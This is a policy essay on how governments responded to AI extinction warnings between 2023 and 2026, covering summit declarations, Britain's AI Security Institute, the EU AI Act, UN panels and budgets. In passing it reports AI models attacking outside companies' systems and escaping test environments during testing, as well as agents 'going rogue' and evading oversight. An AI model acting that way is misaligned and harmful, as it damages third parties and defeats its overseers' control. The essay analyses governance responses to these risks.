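A law requiring every model to pass a test before public release would also not have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. It would not stop a model from attacking another company during a test. Independent evaluators might notice a badly sealed test environment, and shared reports would help other laboratories avoid the same mistake. Still, the Call's main demand doesn't match the evidence its signatories cited for it.

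The leaders' proposal for an international body is the most ambitious in any of these joint texts, though they asked only that states "explore" setting it up. The body would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification means checking that others keep their promises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. In an emergency, the body's power would be limited to calling a meeting. The leaders did not define the thresholds, which the Seoul ministers had set out to do in 2024.

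The leaders also wanted to avoid "widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Governments had made access the main subject in New Delhi, where the declaration didn't contain the word "safety". Including access alongside mandatory testing probably helped to bring in Kenya and South Africa, and it shows that one declaration can cover both subjects.

### Trump at the General Assembly

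The leaders who spoke in New York that week faced "new fears that runaway artificial intelligence could threaten humanity", the Associated Press wrote in *World leaders meet at UN as planet grapples with war* (PBS News, 2026). *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (Euronews, 2026) attributed AI's prominence to the incidents and to warnings from company insiders.

On 22 September Guterres repeated his list of existential threats to the Assembly, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). He warned that people were "increasingly handing over power to machines", citing AI agents "going rogue" and weapons that select their own targets. "Handing over" is closer to the gradual loss of control that British government scientists described in 2023 than to a sudden escape. Xinhua reported that he asked the countries leading in AI to share information on emerging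 safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. Brazil's President, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also wanted regulation, but he spoke about technology without rules, transparency or ethical limits, not threats to human survival.

Trump, speaking after Lula, rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also mocked the extinction warning, putting it more bluntly than Guterres had. According to *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, he claimed that people who had once predicted death from global warming were now saying that "AI is going to kill us all" and that robots would attack.

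Trump argued that the people giving the warning had been wrong before. The argument fails on the facts, because Trump was also wrong about the climate, as Kovac (2026) explained in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. It also misdescribes those people. Kovac noted that Altman and Amodei, who both signed the 2023 statement, had recently called for more regulation and for "pacing" the technology. They run two of the companies whose growth Trump said he did not want to stifle.

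Trump said that every major technology brought challenges and that "we have to be careful". He said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely and law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary, but he repeated his view that the safety warnings were a hoax, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). He objected to other countries having a say. He said AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and that whoever mastered it first would win. Vance had made much the same comparison in Paris in 2025, likening AI to the steam engine.

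He also announced that the US government would call AI "super intelligence" from then on, because "artificial" made it sound fake. A week later, on 29 September, the White House used the new name in the title of its Accord on Super Intelligence.

The new name already had a narrower meaning. Sunak used "super intelligence" in 2023 for AI that humanity might lose control of completely, and campaigners in Britain, Canada and the United States use it for systems that far surpass people. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence the day after Trump's speech. If American officials use the word for every chatbot and translation program, they will need another one for the systems that worry the bill's supporters. Trump seems to have chosen the name because he liked the sound of it, and nothing suggests that he meant to take the word from his critics.

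On 23 September, heads of AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. The declaration that governments signed in Paris in November listed this briefing among the efforts it built on.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris to sign a declaration on AI safety and security. Companies signed it alongside states, so it isn't a communiqué in the usual sense.

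The number of signatories again depends on the date of the source. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, represented by Bengio. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries. The Dutch version omits one company, Sakana AI of Japan, and all the civil society groups. Both versions give 9 November as the day of signing, so some of the differences may be clerical.

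OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists, while Google and Meta are on neither. The United States and China did not sign. Only five of the 20 countries on Finland's September list had signed by 10 November. Germany and the European Commission were among those that had not.

The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version adds "verification". It is a little odd for a declaration to gain a demand after leaders have published it, and the addition is significant because verification was among the tasks September's Call proposed for the international body.

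The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier AI for two groups of dangers. The first is misuse, including in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ("CBRN") weapons. The second is "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The negotiators at Bletchley had described this second danger only as "unintended issues of control". In Paris, governments and two of the leading laboratories named it directly and gave it equal standing with weapons.

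The Paris signatories used a well-known term and left it to the experts who will write the evaluations to explain it. The Seoul ministers, by contrast, had specified ways a model might evade oversight, such as deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

| Subject | The Call, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Mandatory" before release, with independent evaluators | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
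| Test results | Not mentioned | Signatories publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Shutting down a model | Not mentioned | Developers build in the means, "including during training and internal use" |
| International body | States should "explore creating" one | Not mentioned; a role for existing networks of testers |
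| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments offer confidential channels |
| Damage | Not mentioned | Laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm |

The promise about shutting models down addresses what had happened over the summer better than anything else in either text. It applies while a company is still training or testing a model, before the earlier demand for pre-release testing would have taken effect. But it covers only operations within the developer's control, and a company can't switch off a model that anyone may download and run. The developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but promised nothing specific about it.

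The November text is weaker on outside testing. It drops the word "mandatory" and twice qualifies the developers' promise to support independent evaluation, the second time with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models could keep this promise by carrying on as before. The obvious explanation for the softer wording is that the companies signed the text, although their participation also produced the promise about shutdowns, which governments could not have made for them.

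Elsewhere the signatories committed themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment is firm where such standards exist but would have no effect in a country without any.

### From "catastrophic" to "control"

The table counts the same terms as the earlier comparison of summit declarations, plus "serious" and "control". It covers the whole G7 statement on growth, the Call including its title, and the Dutch version of the Paris Declaration.

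| | G7 growth statement, June | The Call, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serious | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Control, in any phrase | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Biological | 0 | 0 | 0, but "CBRN" once |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0, but "CBRN" once |

Governments never put "extinction" in the joint texts. They used "catastrophic" at Bletchley and "severe" in Seoul to explain why frontier AI needs special attention, and the idea of human control has since taken over that role. Neither the September leaders' text nor the Paris Declaration uses the exact phrase "human control". The September leaders wrote "human direction, oversight and control", and the Paris Declaration does not contain the word "human".

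The older vocabulary still appeared in speeches. Guterres and Türk both said "existential", and Trump talked about everyone dying. Speeches and declarations differed in the same way in 2023, when Sunak mentioned extinction in a speech but the Bletchley Declaration did not.

Control is a more practical subject for a government than extinction. If an AI system gets out of its test environment, someone can report when it happened and which computers it reached. The Paris signatories call such events "AI control incidents". Nobody could report on an extinction afterward or run a trial of one. This difference is probably the main reason the requests became more specific between June and November, moving from a discussion among finance ministers to shared evaluation results and a working off switch.

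The term "loss of control" does not indicate how severe the harm could be. It covers both a model that breaks into one company's servers and a model that nobody can stop. The 2023 signatories named the worst outcome but did not explain how it could happen. In 2026, leaders described how trouble might start, but not how it could end. A minister who signed the Paris Declaration has accepted that loss of control is a real risk, but can still believe that the damage would be limited to a brief financial loss for the computer industry.

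The summer's incidents clearly supplied some of the new language. The September leaders described them, and the Paris promise to keep a means of shutdown "during training and internal use" fits them so closely that another source is hard to imagine. The incidents' effect on the general tone is harder to establish. Takaichi had spoken of "serious risks" and the UN's scientists of "catastrophic harm" in June, before OpenAI's disclosure, and the executives' calls for a slowdown would have attracted attention anyway. The signatories also differed. The United States joined the G7 text but not the other two, so the government most likely to object was absent from those.

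France offers the clearest comparison. Macron hosted meetings in Paris in February 2025 and November 2026, and his government led the work on both texts. The 2025 statement, signed by 58 countries, mentioned risks once, in a line about information. The 2026 text covers weapons, misaligned models and loss of control, and had the support of nine countries a day after the signing. A change of host can't explain this difference, though it does explain the differences between some earlier summits. The smaller, more willing group and the meeting's narrower subject explain part of it, but Macron also had to decide that safety deserved its own meeting. The signatories' list of earlier efforts that had prepared the way for them included Seoul, Evian and the September Call, but left out the 2025 Paris summit.

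## What governments did after repeating the warning

Sunak, von der Leyen and Guterres each made proposals when they repeated the extinction warning. By December 2026, governments had carried out most of the proposals for research, testing and advice, but had done much less to compel AI companies to act. The main exception is the EU, which has a binding law with large fines, though it began work on that law two years before the 2023 statement.

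### Britain's institute

Sunak kept his promise of an AI Safety Institute within a week. His government announced at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023 that the existing taskforce would become the institute. Ministers had given the taskforce an initial £100 million that spring.

The institute outlasted his government. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called it an "internationally recognised centre of expertise". The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had "over a hundred" technical staff. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes an exchange from 30 November 2026 in which Burnham, a Labour Prime Minister, credited his Conservative predecessor for the institute and called it a "global asset".

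The institute's budget grew much less steadily than its reputation. The science department's spending plans (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation. A footnote describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the October 2026 Budget would add £120 million. The Treasury did not specify a period, but if the institute spread the money over those four years, its average annual budget would rise from £60 million to £90 million.

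The institute also lost part of its original job. According to the UK Government's text of his speech, Sunak had promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute went on studying loss of control, so the change mainly set back the critics who had wanted more attention to present harms. They had feared that extreme risks would crowd out everyday ones, and the change fits that fear better than Hoes and Gilardi's survey results do, though the government justified it by pointing to crime and national security and did not mention extinction.

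In 2023 Sunak said that companies should not mark their own homework. Three years later, the institute is respected, but it still has no power over the companies whose models it tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that companies that cooperate voluntarily could still withhold an unreleased model, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when the institute judges a model less safe than they do.

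### Britain's missing law

Sunak declined to "rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once the risks were better understood, but it left office that July without passing a law on powerful models.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to go further, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. Because the pledge specifies an actor and an action, anyone can check whether Parliament has passed such a law.

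The promise to legislate weakened almost immediately. In the first King's Speech, the list of planned laws that the monarch reads out for the government, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Some 20 months later, Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech* criticised the government for producing neither a bill nor a consultation, though people had expected a draft bill by the end of 2024. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* confirmed in May 2026 that the next speech did not include a bill either.

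Ministers began to sound firmer in October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, committed the government to "explore" strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities against AI, including systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at ways to report near misses.

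Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that ministers then proposed a new clause for the bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right about its scope, Britain is closer to regulating frontier AI than its ministers admit. But the manifesto promised rules for companies to follow, and the clause would instead give the government powers it might never use. In November, MPs on the business committee still listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps, presumably because the bill had not yet passed.

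Asked on 30 November about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes G20 members will agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. The government has set no timetable for a British law.

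A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK AI law altogether. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports that Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release and feared that Britain might pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He argued that no country could pass such a law on its own.

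Reynolds has a point about access. Britain is a fairly small market, and the companies could decide that complying with a British law is not worth the trouble. But doing without a law does not guarantee access either. Britain had passed no such law when it lost two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, after an order from Washington led the company to shut them down worldwide. The claim that no single country could act is weaker. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain, and the EU, though a much larger market, has already done so.

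Constantin also cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems. Sunak created the institute instead of passing a law, and protecting its access has now become an argument against passing one. The government is also growing more dependent on American AI companies. In October, HM Treasury announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

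### The European Union's law

Von der Leyen had asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, three months after her speech, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to the 2023 statement. National governments and Parliament worked on such rules after that, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made them much more urgent. The rules were still in doubt two months after von der Leyen's speech, when France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

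Under the final law, some general-purpose models count as having "systemic risk". This means that their unusual capabilities could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that the harm could spread through the many products built on them. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer of such a model must:

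- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025. A code of practice published in July 2025, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, explains how a company can meet them. It requires signatories to consider four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties in another way.

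The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge whether it will use them well.

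The Act also has gaps. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes during an early internal test. One of Anthropic's three incidents involved an internal research model.

The EU followed through on von der Leyen's smaller promises. In June 2024, EU governments changed the rules for their shared supercomputers so that AI start-ups could train models on them, and by that December they had chosen the first seven sites for "AI factories" built around such machines. Giving start-ups access to the supercomputers was the only new initiative she had announced in 2023, and it was unrelated to preventing extinction. In September 2024, more than 100 companies signed voluntary pledges to prepare early for the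 AI Act.

### The United Nations and the scientific panels

Guterres had promised to set up an advisory body on AI immediately after a summit in September 2023, but launched it about five weeks late, on 26 October, the same day as Sunak's speech. In *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he asked the body for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on governance, on a shared understanding of the risks, and on using AI for development. He described the dangers to democracy and social cohesion "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", although four months earlier he had called for governments to take the developers' warning of an existential threat seriously.

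The UN advisory body published its interim report on time in December 2023, and its final report in September 2024. The body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and UN members accepted both in the Global Digital Compact that month. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, with 40 experts on the panel.

The advisory body did not recommend an agency like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate that Guterres had admired. Its members thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks grew more serious. No such agency exists, and in September 2026 the leaders behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asked states only to explore the idea, according to the text from the President of the Republic of Finland.

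Governments ended up with two climate-style panels. One is the UN's panel, and the other is Bengio's project, which began at Bletchley as the *State of the Science* report and became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, meeting the governments' deadline. The first full report followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The second came out in February 2026.

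Sunak and von der Leyen had both taken the IPCC as their model. Its member governments approve the summary of each climate report line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the result later. Bengio's writers kept the final say over their text, so they could work faster and write more freely, but governments could also ignore them more easily. According to the January 2025 report, experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it only moderately likely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

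The reports have given governments the shared evidence that Sunak wanted, but governments still describe the risks differently. About two weeks after the second report, 87 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk".

### Scoring the promises

The commitment test asks who has to act, what they must do, by when, with what money, and who checks. The table applies it to five texts, taking from each the promise or request about serious AI risks that does best or, where several do equally well, a representative one. Each answer earns up to two points:

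- Who: two if the speaker or each signatory can keep the promise alone, one if they promise jointly, none if they ask others to act.
- What: two if outsiders could tell whether it had happened, one if they could tell only in part.
- When: two for a date or a scheduled event, one for a rough period.
- Money: two for a new sum, one for existing funds.
- Checks: two for an outside body, one if the promiser has to report on itself.

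| Text | Promise or request | Who | What | When | Money | Checks | Total | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | An institute to test new AI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Kept within a week |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Support for an international research network | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Kept: a network of state institutes met in November 2024 |
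| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Proposals on which capabilities pose severe risks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Missing from the next summit's text |
| The Call, September 2026 | Mandatory testing before release | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Too early to judge |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Too early to judge |

The Seoul score needed the most judgement. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would develop the proposals together, which earns one point for "who" because each could blame the others for a failure. A set of proposals would normally earn two points for "what", because anyone can check whether it exists. But the ministers only "plan" to define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of" having proposals, and they could do that without producing anything, so "what" earns one point. The deadline was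 the next summit, in France, which earns two. They committed no money and named nobody to check progress, so the total is four out of ten, though a more lenient marker might give five.

The Paris Declaration also contains the developers' promise to build in a way to shut models down. That promise would score four too, but it came from companies, and the table covers only governments. In the text from the Government of the Netherlands, the whistleblower promise is the one each government could most easily keep on its own.

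The Call has some of the strongest language of the five, including "mandatory", but scores only two because its signatories were asking other people to act. On a strict reading, its zero for "who" means it is not a commitment. The EU's AI Act would score at least eight, because it specifies which companies must act, what they must do and from what date, and the Commission checks whether they comply.

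The scores are a poor guide to what governments did next. Sunak delivered within a week without having set a date, while the Seoul ministers had no public result by the date they set. Sunak could act alone, but the ministers needed 28 signatories to agree on something difficult. In November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed missing definitions of "acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among the ten gaps it identified.

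### "Global priority" in budgets

If governments had literally ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, their budgets ought to show it.

| Country and period | AI safety | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025/26 and 2023 | £66 million for the AI Security Institute | About £1.5 billion a year on biological security, as of June 2023 | 1 to 23 |
| United States, fiscal year 2024 | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute | About $2.6 billion on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | 1 to 260 |
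| Britain, October 2026 Budget | £120 million extra for the AI Security Institute | £165 million for a biosecurity initiative | 1 to 1.4 |

The British figure for biological security comes from the government's strategy of June 2023 and covers animal and plant diseases as well as pandemics. The American nuclear programme secures bomb-making material around the world, which costs far more than testing software. So the ratios don't measure how worried either government was, but they show that public spending on AI safety was far lower than spending on biological or nuclear security.

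In DSIT's plans, the institute has the smallest budget of the nine bodies and programmes listed, at about 0.4% of the £55.4 billion they cover between 2026 and 2030. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, receives six times as much.

The October 2026 figures misleadingly suggest a sudden move towards equality. The £165 million for biosecurity is partly AI spending too, because £100 million of it pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The £165 million also adds to existing spending on disease. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) put the whole package at £500 million, but that includes AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A government could sensibly fund the whole package without believing that AI could cause extinction.

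The word "alongside" in the 2023 statement never meant equal spending, and some of the measures that matter most cost governments little. A law requiring companies to test their models, for example, mostly costs the companies money. Leaders also show their priorities by how they use their time, and Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and to chair a new Cabinet committee on it. By late 2026, AI had become a British priority when measured by leaders' time, but not when measured by spending.

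### Did the agenda change?

This record could mean that the warning helped change governments' agendas. If so, governments should have given the issue more attention, money and staff and passed more laws on it, and these increases should have lasted through elections, new leaders and a change of fashion.

Some of what governments set up has lasted. The British institute survived a change of government, Bengio's report continued under three summit hosts, and the EU's law is now in force. Narayan told an audience in October 2026 that Burnham had given him a seat at the Cabinet table as AI minister because Britain took the subject seriously.

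The British budget is hard to reconcile with the warning. In October 2025, two years after Sunak's speech, officials were planning to give the institute slightly less each year until 2030. Those plans are consistent with wanting to keep the institute, but not with considering AI risk as urgent as nuclear war. The funding increase came only after AI models had attacked outside systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the new money with growing concern about those incidents. The Paris and New Delhi texts are also hard to reconcile with the warning, since attention to extreme risks had nearly disappeared from the summits by early 2026.

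The agenda seems to have changed in 2026, but the incidents explain the timing much better than the 2023 statement does. A few months is too short a time to know whether the change will last.

### Talk in place of action

A less flattering reading, rhetorical adoption, is that leaders took up the language because it was easier than acting. The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson gave the best-known account of how this works in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). An organisation such as a government faces conflicting demands and cannot meet them all. It can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it formally decides, and a third with what it does. On this account, strong talk can make action less likely, because people who hear their worry acknowledged may stop pressing. Brunsson did not think this required anyone to lie, and he thought such organisations might need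 some hypocrisy to survive.

Applied to AI, Brunsson's account predicts that governments that have decided not to act will give the strongest warnings, and that governments will keep making promises that no one carries out.

Britain's handling of AI law fits this pattern. Sunak gave his gravest speech on AI while refusing to regulate it. Labour put binding rules in its manifesto, softened them in the King's Speech and then left them out. On 30 November 2026, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and told MPs, according to Byrne's transcript, that "humans have to remain in control of this technology". Six days later, Reynolds ruled out the law that would have given a British official some of that control. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had already described a government that presents itself as a world leader on AI rules while struggling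 to agree on how far they should go.

But Brunsson's account leaves too much unexplained. The institute has a hundred technical experts, whom people who only wanted to look concerned would not have needed. The EU acted more than anyone but said very little about extinction. If talking about extinction were an easy way to avoid action, the British ministers who answered Fairfax, Foster and other campaigners should have been happy to use the word, but they avoided it even when someone invited them to use it.

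### Words that bind later

That reluctance makes more sense if ministers think they can be held to their words later. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described how this can happen in *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the EU's expansion into eastern Europe. For decades, western European leaders had said that their community was open to every European democracy. This required nothing of them while communist governments ruled the east. After 1989 the new democracies asked to join, and several members had good reason to refuse because they stood to lose farm subsidies and regional funds. But the applicants and their supporters quoted the old promises back at them. The reluctant governments could not refuse without looking like hypocrites to one another, so they gave way, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

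Schimmelfennig used the term "rhetorical entrapment" for the pressure on speakers to act on principles they have stated publicly. It requires somebody who will quote the statement back and an audience whose opinion matters to the speaker, but nobody has to change their mind. For AI, the theory predicts that campaigners will use leaders' earlier words against them, and that governments will slowly make concessions they would not otherwise have chosen.

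Campaigners have used governments' words. ControlAI, for example, built its British text around Labour's promise of binding regulation. Peter Kyle, who in 2023 had asked Sunak to "back up his words" on AI, later became the minister responsible for a law that never appeared. In November 2026 Byrne noted that Burnham's principles echoed those in his own committee's report, which made it easier to ask why the government had not accepted the rest of the report.

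The institute may also constrain ministers in a way that Schimmelfennig did not describe. On 29 November its staff wrote to Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read the passage to MPs and published the letter. In 2023 Sunak had to quote outsiders to make a warning of this kind. Now that a government body has given one, a minister who wants to dismiss it has to disagree with the government's own experts.

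Still, the governments have not conceded the main thing. Reynolds rejected a law on national television, apparently without much embarrassment. His reply about losing access also shows how a government can get out of the trap by accepting the principle and arguing that acting on it would backfire. The western European governments took many years to give way, so three years without a British law don't refute the prediction, though they don't support it either.

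Campaigners' most effective quotation is Labour's pledge to regulate, which the party made in its own name. When Sunak quoted the 2023 statement, he was reporting what other people believed, so it would be hard to hold anyone to those words. His own sentence about leaders having a responsibility "to act" would be more useful to campaigners, but he has left office and his successors never said it.

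### Why the order of events proves little

Sunak quoted the statement and then opened an institute. The warning may have led him to open it, but there are at least three other explanations.

Governments may have made their plans before they repeated the warning. Ministers had already funded the taskforce and hired AI experts to test models, and they would quite likely have made the team permanent anyway. Leaders also choose quotations to suit policies they have already decided on, as von der Leyen probably did with the AI Act.

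A common cause may have led governments both to repeat the warning and to act on AI. ChatGPT's success alarmed scientists, company heads and officials in the same few months, and some of them signed the statement while some wrote policy. Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, in the speech in which she applied "existential" to a faulty healthcare algorithm, and she did not quote the statement. Competition with Britain may have sped up the American decision, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a government could set up an institute without quoting the statement.

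Burnham may also have been responding mainly to later events, which gave him reason enough to speak as he did without the 2023 statement. He told MPs that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had reached Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and one on the benefits department had just shown what such attacks could do. He also cited conversations with people at the AI companies, some of whom now thought governments needed to intervene.

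Better evidence of an effect would be a private record of ministers discussing the statement before they chose a policy, or a decision that went against their existing plans. The closest public example is Sunak's choice to make extreme risks the subject of his summit, but the same company heads had given him their view in person a week before the statement came out.

The statement could have mattered less directly, by making it respectable for officials to work on extreme risks, as its organisers hoped. This effect would be hard to detect, because it would show up as meetings that nobody thought strange and jobs that ambitious people agreed to take. It would not depend on any leader reading the statement aloud.

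The firmest rules come from texts that do not use the word "extinction", in part because officials can test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent but cannot test whether it would cause extinction. Legislators who find the idea of extinction absurd also have many other reasons to vote for such rules. The evaluators, incident reports and powers to withdraw a model that protect people from a cyber-attack would also be useful against a system that nobody could control.

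Another advantage of the milder wording was that lawmakers could copy it. The preamble to the AI Act explains systemic risk partly by listing dangers that "international approaches" had identified. The list includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears in the Bletchley Declaration. It also includes models that make copies of themselves and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", both from the G7's code of conduct. Diplomats had agreed on those phrases in autumn 2023 for non-binding texts, and within a year lawmakers were using them to help explain a law with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.
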